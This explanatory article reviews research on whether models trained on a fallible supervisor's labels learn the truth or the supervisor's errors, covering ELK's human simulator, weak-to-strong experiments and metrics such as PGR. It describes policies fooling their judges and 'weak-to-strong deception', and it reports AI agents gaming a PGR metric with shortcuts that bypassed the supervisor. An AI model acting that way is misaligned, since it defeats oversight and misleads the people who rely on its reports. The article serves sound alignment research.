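# Do trained students, probes and reward models learn their supervisors' errors or the truth?

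## Two things a model can learn from a supervisor who makes mistakes

Much of machine learning uses labeled examples. People label emails as spam or legitimate, or computer programs as correct or faulty, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. The supervisor is whoever or whatever supplies the labels, often a human rater but sometimes another model or a sensor. The student is the model trained on those labels.

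A student trained on labels from a supervisor who makes mistakes can learn one of two things. It can learn the property the supervisor was trying to record, such as whether a program is correct, or it can learn to predict the label, such as whether this supervisor would call the program correct. Both give the same answer when the supervisor is right. When the supervisor is wrong, a student that has learned the property still answers correctly, while one that has learned to predict the label repeats the mistake.

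A spam filter that learns its supervisor's errors loses some accuracy, but the problem is more serious when models do work that people cannot check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer can reliably tell whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. If a student trained on that reviewer's verdicts has learned what safe code is, its answers are most useful for programs the reviewer cannot judge correctly. But if it has only learned to predict the verdicts, it will approve the same dangerous programs as the reviewer.

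### The diamond and the camera

The usual illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The report describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. The building has more sensors and moving parts than its owner can operate, so an AI system operates them. Part of that system is a prediction model, which takes a camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches for a sequence whose forecast looks good to a human viewer.

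Some sequences lead to a bad outcome even though the picture looks good. The diamond in the picture might be a fake, or the camera might no longer show the room. In a variant from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. If the screen goes up between two frames, a person watching the footage sees nothing odd. But the prediction model had to take account of the screen to make an accurate forecast, so it has information that the viewer lacks. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting such information out of the model.

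The natural remedy is to add a second output to the prediction model, the reporter, which uses the model's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers train the reporter on people's answers to questions about scenarios simple enough that anyone can see what happened. They hope it will still answer well when the scenario is too complicated for people to follow.

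Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates the model's own representation of what happened into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
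|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it behind a screen | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

If the human labels contain no mistakes, both reporters fit them perfectly, and which one training produces depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to favor one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Systematic mistakes in the labels make the simulator more likely, because it can reproduce them.

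Both kinds of reporter can also arise outside the vault example. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the same two terms to language models. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) rename the human simulator an "evaluation simulator", because the evaluator need not be human. Their example is a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. Even when every label is correct, the training doesn't determine whether the model learns to predict correctness or the engineer's judgment. The two predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

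Friedl and colleagues also distinguish a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which the model itself considers most probable. A direct translator is honest, so it is right only as often as the model is. This distinction makes experiments difficult, because experimenters can check answers against the facts but have no independent record of what a model believes.

### Why experiments need a supervisor who is out of its depth

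A translator and a simulator give the same answer when the supervisor is right and the model knows the answer too, so these items can't show which one training has produced. The evidence has to come from items where the supervisor is wrong and the experimenter knows the truth. The second condition is hard to meet because the worry is about questions that no human can settle. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that an experiment in a field where human experts struggle would have no ground truth to measure against. Researchers therefore build smaller versions of the problem, in which the experimenter knows the answers to questions that are too hard for the supervisor.

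Burns and colleagues put a small language model in the human's place. They first finetune it on correct labels, which means continuing its training on one specific task, to produce a supervisor of middling accuracy. The supervisor then labels new items, making some mistakes, and the researchers finetune a more capable model on those labels. This is called weak-to-strong training. For comparison, they also finetune the capable model on correct labels and treat its score as the ceiling. They use the ceiling as a rough measure of everything the capable model knows, since there is no record of its beliefs. The experiments are quick because no people take part, and they work with any task that has known answers. However, a small model's mistakes may not resemble the ones people would make about a superhuman system, which Burns and colleagues list among the limits of their analogy. The student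 usually ends up more accurate than its supervisor. In their summary of the theory in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) write that the student inherits only part of the supervisor's error.

Another design keeps human supervisors but puts them at a disadvantage. In "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, the model's ability lies between that of its supervisors and that of experts, who only grade the result at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version without training the model further. They gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and let them question a language model for help. The researchers used known answers in place of experts. One of the five participants on this task scored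 89% unaided, compared with 49% for the other four, and the researchers left that person out of the results. They also excluded an outlier from a second group, which worked on specialized exam questions. The exclusions make sense because the experiment was meant to study supervisors who can't do the task themselves. Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users who lack software expertise act as the supervisors, and the expert takes no part until the evaluation.

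Mallen and colleagues built 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and labeled each set twice, once correctly and once by a faulty rule of their own. In the addition set, the faulty rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 25 + 13 = 48 true and 25 + 13 = 38 false. They therefore know both the correct answer to every question and the answer the erring supervisor would give.

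The faulty rule is an example of systematic error, a mistake that anyone who knows its pattern can predict from the question alone. A rater who always mistakes a confident tone for accuracy also makes systematic errors. Random errors follow no such pattern, as when a rater hits the wrong key on one item in twenty. A human simulator can learn the pattern of systematic errors and repeat them on new questions, but it can't use past random errors to predict where the next one will occur.

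### What the student can be

The student may be a whole language model, as in the work of Burns and colleagues, but some of the most direct evidence comes from probes, which are much smaller. A probe is a classifier, usually a linear one, that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for "true". Probes come closest to ARC's reporter of all the students in this research, because they use another model's internal state to answer questions.

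Raters compare several answers to the same request and say which they prefer, and a reward model is trained to predict which of two new answers they would choose. It too can learn which answer is better or which one the raters would pick.

Developers then use the reward model to train a policy, the model whose answers users will see. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy until its answers score highly with the reward model or another judge. Unlike a probe, a policy writes the answers that the judge grades, so it can succeed by fooling the judge, just as the SmartVault's search for actions can succeed by fooling the viewer.

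### Measuring how much of the error a student copies

Two numbers recur in weak-to-strong experiments. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between its supervisor and its ceiling:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling − supervisor score)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it has reached the ceiling. Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test items on which the two give the same answer.

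Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right, and the student's ceiling is 90%. After training on the supervisor's labels, the student agrees with 95% of the supervisor's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The student is then right on 665 of the 700 questions the supervisor got right. On the other 300, it repeats 180 mistakes and corrects 120. Its accuracy is (665 + 120) / 1,000, or 78.5%. Its PGR is (78.5 − 70) / (90 − 70), or 0.425. Its overall agreement with the supervisor is (665 + 180) / 1,000, or 84.5%.

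The table compares the student in the example with three others: a pure imitator, a student that is 90% accurate whether or not the supervisor is right, and a student that is as accurate as the one in the example but has a different pattern of mistakes.

| Student | Right, of the 700 the supervisor gets right | Right, of the 300 it gets wrong | Accuracy | PGR | Agreement | Supervisor errors repeated |
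|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure imitator | 700 | 0 | 70% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Student in the example | 665 | 120 | 78.5% | 0.425 | 84.5% | 60% |
| Same accuracy, less copying | 595 | 190 | 78.5% | 0.425 | 70.5% | 37% |
| 90% accurate throughout | 630 | 270 | 90% | 1 | 66% | 10% |

The student in the example has a PGR of 0.425 but still repeats three in five of its supervisor's mistakes. The less imitative student in the third row has the same PGR, because PGR depends only on the net reduction in errors. The first student corrects 120 of the supervisor's errors and adds 35 of its own, while the other corrects 190 and adds 105, so both make 85 fewer errors than the supervisor.

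Overall agreement gives some evidence of whether a student has learned its supervisor's mistakes. A student that never erred would agree with this supervisor exactly 70% of the time, so any agreement above 70% must include some shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues interpret high agreement in their experiments this way. They also report agreement separately for items the supervisor gets right and items it gets wrong, and the second figure is the relevant one for imitation.

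Even that figure needs a baseline, because the student and supervisor may independently get a hard question wrong, and with only two possible answers, they will then give the same wrong answer. In the ceiling run, the student makes 100 mistakes. If all of them were among the supervisor's 300, the student would share a third of the supervisor's errors without having copied any. The 60% in the example is well above that.

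High agreement with the teacher doesn't show that a student has learned the truth either. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) finds conditions in which a student closely matches a teacher that misses part of the truth, while the student's error against the truth stays large. The range of these conditions widens as the teacher misses more.

PGR has two further weaknesses. First, it is unstable when the supervisor and ceiling nearly coincide, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In one of the datasets of Mallen and colleagues, a set of questions about authors, the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64 to two decimal places, and the PGR of different methods ranged from about −24 to above 5. Second, PGR does not show where an improvement came from. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes AI agents that looked for training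 methods with a high PGR. On a set of math problems, one agent ignored the weak supervisor and had the strong model choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually correct. The full account of the project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a similar shortcut on coding problems, where an agent grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were right more often. Anthropic disqualified such entries, but they show that a method can recover much of the gap without the student learning anything from its supervisor.

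For probes, researchers mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. To test whether a probe follows the truth or the erring labels, Mallen and colleagues compute AUROC only on items where the two disagree. The supervisor calls every true item in that subset false and every false item true, so a probe that tracks the truth scores 1 and a probe that tracks the supervisor scores 0. On all 1,000 questions of the worked example, by contrast, a probe that only reproduced the supervisor's answers would score about 0.7, assuming the supervisor errs equally often on true and false items.

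## Why wrong labels favor a model that predicts the labeler

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the labels. Suppose people watch footage of 1,000 attempted robberies at the SmartVault and record whether the diamond is still there afterwards. In ten cases, a fake fools them. A direct translator correctly reports those ten thefts, which raises its loss because each report contradicts the label. A human simulator repeats the ten wrong answers and has a loss of zero. If training selects between them on loss alone, it will produce the simulator.

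Christiano and colleagues discuss this problem in "Avoiding data errors", an appendix to their report. Training a direct translator seems to require labels with no systematic error. With too many errors, the simulator's lower loss outweighs any inductive bias toward the translator.

Removing the errors only makes the two reporters fit the labels equally well again, and even labels from a better-informed person may not distinguish them. In one scheme the report describes for getting better labels, one person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person who is watching. The operator knows what happened and supplies the label. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who checks only three others will think the diamond is safe, so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong. But a reporter that simulates a person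 who checks all hundred gets it right. That reporter fails only when a theft depends on something no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory. The operator could not have planned such a theft, so the training data contains no example that would expose the failure.

### The strawberry and the button

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an earlier version of the argument in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article he last edited in 2016. In his example, an AI system has to learn what it means for a strawberry to be on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of its webcam, and a second person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. A causal chain leads to each button press. Someone puts a strawberry on the pedestal, and the second person sees it, decides that it is a strawberry, and presses the button.

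The designers want the system to learn about the strawberry, but a concept that refers to a later step in the causal chain fits the button presses better. If a plastic strawberry fools the second person, the concept "things she takes for strawberries" predicts the press, unlike "strawberries". If she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, even a perfect model of her perception gets the label wrong, and only a model of everything that can press the button gets it right. The later concepts fit the correct labels just as well, since a real strawberry also affects the label through her eyes and hand. Yudkowsky concludes that, in the limit of advanced intelligence, the best classifier of the labels will always include the person who presses the button.

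He considers a learning algorithm that keeps the person out of the concept, but a sufficiently complicated description of the object could still contain an implicit model of what fools her. For example, "strawberries, and red plastic objects of roughly this shape" doesn't mention a person, yet it reproduces her mistake. A student can therefore copy a supervisor's errors without fully simulating the supervisor, by learning the truth about most cases and a rule for the exceptions.

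### The cost of an error in bits

How much errors favor the simulator depends on the number of labels and how predictable the errors are. An idealized learner that weighs fit against complexity illustrates this. It chooses the model that gives the shortest complete description of the labels, in bits. That description consists of the model itself and any further information needed to recover the exact labels from the model's predictions.

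Suppose there are N yes-or-no labels, a share e of them is wrong, and the translator knows every true answer. The translator can allow for the errors by treating each label as wrong with probability e. The further information then takes about N × H(e) bits, where H is the binary entropy:

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

At an error rate of 1%, each correct label takes 0.0145 bits to encode and each wrong one takes 6.64 bits. For 10,000 labels, the 9,900 correct ones take about 144 bits and the 100 wrong ones about 664, for a total of 808 bits. A million labels take about 80,800 bits.

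A simulator that predicts every error needs no extra bits to record the errors, but its description has to include a model of the labeler. Suppose this model makes the simulator's description 5,000 bits longer than the translator's. The table leaves out the bits that both descriptions share. In its third row, all the errors fall in a recognizable 5% of cases, such as badly lit scenes, where the labeler is wrong one time in five. The overall error rate is still 1%.

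| Model | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 808 bits | 80,800 bits |
| Simulator, every error predictable | 5,000 bits | 5,000 bits |
| Simulator, errors partly predictable | 5,361 bits | 41,100 bits |
| Simulator, errors random | 5,808 bits | 85,800 bits |

With 10,000 labels, the translator has the shortest description in every case. With a million, the simulator's is shorter if the errors are even partly predictable. If every error is predictable, the simulator's description becomes shorter at about 62,000 labels. If the errors are random, it never does, because a model of the labeler adds bits to the description without predicting any more of the labels.

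By the same calculation, the banana peel is a weak example. Treating one mislabeled scarf as noise takes under seven bits, and describing a rule about peels on the control room floor would almost certainly take more. This learner would adopt the rule only if slips repeatedly caused wrong labels.

The calculation is only an illustration. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, works differently from the learner described here. It changes the network's weights in many small steps, doesn't compare the lengths of descriptions, and often stops long before the network has fitted every label. The figure of 5,000 bits is also invented, and in practice the simulator might be simpler than the translator. Christiano and colleagues point out that the translator has to connect human concepts to the model's picture of the world, which may take more work as that picture grows. The description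 of how a person reasons stays the same size. So for a large enough model, simplicity could favor the simulator even if every label is correct.

Christiano's post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives another reason the simulator might be simple. An AI system that already predicts people as part of its work can reuse that machinery to predict their answers, but it may have to build new machinery to put its own beliefs into words. The ELK report gives this possibility little attention because a reporter prevented from reusing the machinery could still build its own model of people.

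### Why ARC treats label errors as the lesser problem

Yudkowsky mostly emphasizes the quality of the labels, while Christiano and colleagues leave it to an appendix, mainly because they think perfect labels would not be enough. Researchers probably have to change the training method anyway, and until they know how, they can't say what kind of data it will need or how accurate the data must be.

They also expect that if a good training method's inductive bias favors the translator when the labels are perfect, it will still favor the translator when a few labels are wrong. The idealized learner suggests how many errors such a method might tolerate. A translator whose description is 5,000 bits shorter can withstand fully predictable errors in up to 11% of 10,000 labels, but in only about 0.04% of a million labels. An error rate that is tolerable in a small experiment can therefore be far too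 high for a large training run.

One way to stay within the margin is to train the reporter on fewer labels. If 10,000 are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will probably leave no errors in the training set. The report gives two reasons for caution about relying on this. Some methods that speed up learning, such as letting the reporter share parameters with the prediction model, may favor the simulator. And in the hardest cases, where translation is complicated, the translator may need a lot of data.

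Another remedy is a less strict loss. A reader pointed out under Christiano's post that a model that has to match a person's answer word for word gains from modeling that person even if every answer is true, since a correct answer can be phrased in many ways and only one is the label. The proposed alternative is to generate a second answer to the same question and penalize the first only if a person judges it unambiguously worse. A true answer then goes unpenalized unless someone is confident that it is wrong. The method works poorly for probabilities, because a forecast that the diamond has a 10% chance of staying put is not clearly wrong even if the diamond does stay put. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking the reporter for plain answers about many sampled outcomes and calculating the probability from those. Christiano replied to the reader that the approach still had a lot of problems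 and might not be fixable.

With this kind of loss, only confident mistakes do harm, so a second AI system could help by acting as a critic and pointing out ways a person's judgment might be wrong. If the person becomes unsure, the case drops out of the training set. Christiano and colleagues think this should be fairly easy for a system that can predict both the truth and what people will believe. Losing many cases is acceptable as long as enough remain in which people are justifiably confident. But a sufficiently sophisticated critic might be able to make people doubt anything. To keep the critic honest, they would rely on other methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, so the remedy for bad labels depends on partial success with a closely related problem.

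The strictest target in the appendix is an error rate of about one in a billion, for collecting a billion labels without a mistake. At that rate, a billion labels would contain one error on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. The authors think realistic levels of care could achieve this rate, though it might cost too much to be equally careful about every label. They suggest concentrating on the labels that matter most. If a handful of wrong labels makes training produce the simulator instead of the translator, those labels must have an unusually large influence on the reporter's answers in cases where the two disagree. Researchers could look for such labels with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changed a model's behavior, and then discard them or check them again. They would need to test on some cases where the simulator and translator disagree,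 and keep those cases out of the training set.

Whether one in a billion is realistic depends on the kind of error. If each rater is wrong 1% of the time and the raters err independently, a majority vote of eleven is wrong less than once in a billion. But if the same fake fools all eleven, the vote is wrong too. According to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, sampling people's answers often enough deals with random errors, but a safe training procedure must also be robust to people who are systematically wrong. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors when people check the work of AI models more capable than themselves.

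A low error rate on ordinary cases may also not hold for answers that an AI system has optimized for approval. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that optimization will concentrate the mistakes of AI agents doing safety research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The appendix's proposals are most plausible for a fixed set of simple cases that people have time to examine closely, and less plausible when the model being trained helps produce the cases.

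### What the argument predicts about experiments

If this argument holds for real training, students should copy more of a supervisor's errors as they train on more of its labels. A student has to learn the supervisor's habits only once, however many labels there are, while each further batch contains more mistakes that those habits explain.

A model should also copy more errors from a supervisor whose mistakes follow a pattern than from one who is wrong equally often but unpredictably. Yudkowsky proposed a similar test, a toy model in which the labeler "sometimes make[s] mistakes in a regular way". Mallen and colleagues used such a labeler, a faulty addition rule.

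The prediction about the student's ability is harder to test. A student can copy a mistake only if it can recognize what misleads the supervisor, so copying should increase as the student gets better at modeling the supervisor. Yudkowsky warns that a system might understand strawberries during development and the labeler only later, so its good behavior early on would be poor evidence of how it will behave later. His toy model includes regularities in the labeler that the system can discover only at test time. But a more capable student usually knows more about the subject too, which makes the true answers easier to learn. Comparing small and large students measures both effects together. To separate them, an experiment would have to vary the student's knowledge of the supervisor independently of its knowledge of the subject.

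## How much of a weak teacher's error a strong student copies

Most work on weak supervisors, also called weak teachers, reuses the experiments of Burns and colleagues. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Their baseline is plain finetuning, in which the student learns to match the supervisor's labels and nothing counters the supervisor's mistakes.

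The language tasks come from 22 public datasets on subjects such as reading comprehension, science and ethics. Burns and colleagues turned them all into yes-or-no questions, with the two answers about equally common, so guessing scores 50%. Each supervisor trained on half of a dataset and labeled the other half with probabilities, such as a 70% chance of "yes". In the chess task, a model reads the moves that led to a position and writes the best next move. The preference task uses the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The "correct" label in that task is a human labeler's choice between two answers, so a supervisor is counted as wrong when it disagrees with the labeler.

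| Task | PGR after plain finetuning | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median) | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Falls |
| ChatGPT preferences | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, so they did not simply reproduce the labels. In chess, however, some students with much weaker supervisors played worse than the same model without finetuning. The size of the gap between supervisor and student also matters for image models. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on OpenAI's vision benchmark, PGR (the share of the performance gap recovered) is high when the supervisor performs close to the student's ceiling and limited when it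 performs far below it.

### Signs that students learn the mistakes

Burns and colleagues looked for copying in two ways. First, they tracked the student's accuracy during training. With unlimited labels, a student that fits them perfectly becomes an exact copy of its supervisor and has a PGR of 0. On the preference data, students much larger than their supervisors moved in that direction. Their accuracy rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of a single pass through the labels. The students had seen no example twice, so they were probably learning patterns in their supervisors' mistakes that carried over to new items, rather than memorizing individual wrong labels.

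To measure how much this reduced accuracy, the researchers found the point in training at which each student scored best on the true labels. Stopping there would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on the preference data. On the language tasks, it would have raised PGR by 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by 0.10 compared with stopping when the student best matched the supervisor on held-out items. This stopping rule requires the true labels, and choosing the best of many noisy scores slightly exaggerates the gain. Still, the results suggest that students' answers are more accurate partway through training than at the end.

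After plain finetuning, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students shared some of their supervisors' mistakes. The gap was often noticeable, and it appeared in all three tasks and at all model sizes.

Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Larger students also know more of the answers, and in these experiments that knowledge outweighed any greater ability to model a supervisor. The trend therefore doesn't show that larger models are worse at modeling supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models when finetuning data is limited. They expect human errors to be easier for future models to imitate.

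In chess, agreement also fell as students got larger, but so did performance gap recovered (PGR). A chess student can reject its supervisor's bad move and play a different bad one, so lower agreement in chess is weaker evidence that the student learned the truth.

A further experiment suggests that a student can learn more than its answers show. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained with correct labels on the original model's activations averaged 72% accuracy, while finetuning the whole model on correct labels averaged 82%. When the researchers first finetuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%, noticeably better than the weakly supervised student's own answers. Training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, even though its outputs repeated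 some of the supervisor's errors.

### A loss that lets the student disagree

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. For an item x, let f(x) be the student's current probability of "yes" and w(x) the supervisor's. The method converts the student's probability into a firm answer s(x), which is 1 if f(x) exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is then

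L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), s(x))

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. The weight α starts at 0, so the student first learns the task from the supervisor alone. Over the first 20% of training it rises steadily to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold moves so that exactly half the items in each batch count as "yes", which matches the balance of the data. In most settings this adjustment made little difference, but in a few it helped considerably.

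The formula is equivalent to training the student toward the target (1 − α)w(x) + αs(x). Suppose the true answer is "yes", the supervisor wrongly gives it a probability of 0.3, and the student leans slightly toward "yes". Plain finetuning would pull the student toward 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training strengthens the student's correct answer. But if the supervisor correctly gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student leans toward "no", the target is 0.175, and training strengthens the student's mistake.

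Once α passes 0.5, the target always favors the student's firm answer, however confident the supervisor is. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. The supervisor therefore has most of its influence early, so the method resembles early stopping and should help when the student learns the task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. Burns and colleagues found that it also made students agree less with their supervisors, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few settings, students agreed with the true answers more often than with the labels they had trained on.

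The loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning for smaller students. It also helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in ability, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. The balancing step is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. The researchers used different methods for the other two tasks, chess and preferences. In chess, each model supervised a slightly larger one in a chain, which improved PGR most for the largest students. On preferences, they first trained the student to predict the text of the answers, without showing it which ones people preferred, and PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2.

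A student can copy its supervisor less without becoming more accurate. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students reproduce the supervisor's labels less well, especially early in training, but they ended up no more accurate.

### When student and supervisor make different mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures copying in more detail. The researchers paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained them on 15 of the language tasks, using the confidence loss. They then sorted the test items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model (the same student finetuned on correct labels) were each right.

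On items where only the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's mistake the other 28.1%. On items where only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. So when the two models disagreed, the student gave the ceiling model's answer more often than the supervisor's, whether or not it was correct.

The student would probably have made some of the 28% of mistakes even without the supervisor's labels. The researchers attribute the 42% to knowledge the student gained from its supervisor, but two training runs of the same model also differ by chance. The averages imply that the ceiling model was wrong on about half of all the supervisor's mistakes, so a student that repeats one of those may not have copied it.

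Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes were initially less similar to their supervisors'. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. This fits Li and Cai's theoretical result that a supervisor's value depends not only on its accuracy but also on which of its errors the student can represent. This pattern may also limit future gains, because the researchers found that more capable models made more similar mistakes across 130 language models.

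### The training objective affects copying

Researchers can also measure copying by planting a mistake in the supervisor and counting how often the student repeats it. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) finetuned supervisors to end about a fifth of their lists one item early, which the students almost never did. The supervisors were larger than the students, so this was not a weak-to-strong experiment, but it shows how much the training objective matters when everything else stays the same.

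In this setup, the student writes its own answers and the supervisor grades every token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers compared two training objectives, both optimal when the student matches the supervisor exactly. Forward KL trains the student toward each token the supervisor would have chosen. Within 42 training steps, it raised students' rate of the planted mistake by 13 to 23 percentage points on average. Reverse KL changes a token's score in proportion to how likely the student already is to choose it, so it has little effect on a mistake the student rarely makes. It raised the rate by less than 0.05 percentage points.

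But reverse KL may only delay the copying. When training ran five times longer, one student picked up the mistake in three of eight runs. Versions of that student that already made the mistake in about one answer in a thousand picked it up within the original 42 steps. Copying can also be hard to see, because some students made the mistake only when the researchers sampled answers at random, not when they always took the most likely token.

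*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) included a related loss, reverse KL, in a comparison of several methods for training a 14-billion-parameter student. The supervisors were GPT-2 and a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Reverse KL beat plain finetuning in all six comparisons.

| Supervisor | Task | Plain finetuning | Confidence loss | Reverse KL | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
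| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (reading) | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (commonsense) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 1.8 billion | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.8 billion | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 1.8 billion | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

The scores in the table are PGRs, and Lang and colleagues did not report how many of the supervisor's mistakes the students repeated. The negative score can't come from copying alone, because a perfect copy of the supervisor would score 0. On BoolQ, GPT-2 was right only 65% of the time, so the student may have learned too little from GPT-2's labels before the confidence loss began to reinforce the student's own guesses.

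### Choosing which labels to use

The last column of the table shows the method Lang and colleagues propose. They use other datasets with correct labels to train a classifier that predicts whether the student knows the answer to a question. If the classifier gives a probability above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise the student trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. The method had the highest PGR in every comparison, but it needs some questions with known answers and a classifier that still works on new subjects.

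Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead estimate how reliable the supervisor is. They train a small network, again on a dataset with known answers, to predict from the supervisor's activations whether its answer is correct. On new datasets, they keep only the labels the network rates highest. One supervisor answered 53% of general knowledge questions correctly, but 98% of its labels that they kept were correct. In five of eight pairings, students trained on the kept labels did about as well as students trained on correct ones, and in one they did significantly better.

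Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure how much of the improvement from training on correct labels a method recovers, starting from the student's score before finetuning. This measure can differ greatly from PGR. In one pairing, the supervisor scored 43.1%. The student scored 73.8% before finetuning, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. The PGR of the randomly chosen labels is 0.83, but the student would score 0.81 with no finetuning. By the researchers' measure, randomly chosen weak labels recovered 12% of the possible improvement and selected ones recovered 96%.

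They report accuracy and the share of correct labels, but not how many errors the student copied. Selection reduces copying mostly by removing mistakes before the student sees them. But on one set of hard math problems, nearly a third of the selected labels were wrong, and students still recovered over 90% of the improvement. Wrong answers to math problems may be too varied for a student to learn a pattern from them. The network also worked less well when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess, so its training set has to resemble the task it is used on.

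Supervisors may be even less reliable on data unlike their own training data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs, then used its labels to train students on images with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor, so it lost some of the supervisor's right answers as well as repeating some of its wrong ones. The proposed remedy is to train the student first on images that several supervisors label the same way, and then have it learn how much weight to give each supervisor. The student usually ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it had no true labels. The paper reports accuracy and PGR for classification and, for text generation, how often GPT-4o preferred the student's answers, but none of these measures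 counts copied errors.

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, worry that a student learning to reason about biology will copy the systematic errors of its automated supervisors. They therefore choose labels for individual reasoning steps by checking whether the supervisors agree about each step and whether they also agree about similar steps. An error that all the supervisors make across a whole class of steps would pass both checks.

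### Doing well only where the supervisor can check

A student can also make mistakes that are absent from its supervisor's labels. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, trained students to pick the less harmful of two responses while also giving them a second, conflicting goal. In one version, the loss rewarded the student for harmful choices it was already inclined to make. In another, the student also trained on examples of helpful responses. The researchers then examined the items that the student got right without the second goal but wrong with it.

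Yang and colleagues counted how many of these new mistakes fell on items that the student knew and the supervisor didn't. A model counts as knowing an item if, after finetuning on correct labels, it gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. Almost every experiment produced some mistakes of this kind, and their share of the new mistakes grew with the gap in ability between student and supervisor. They call this weak-to-strong deception.

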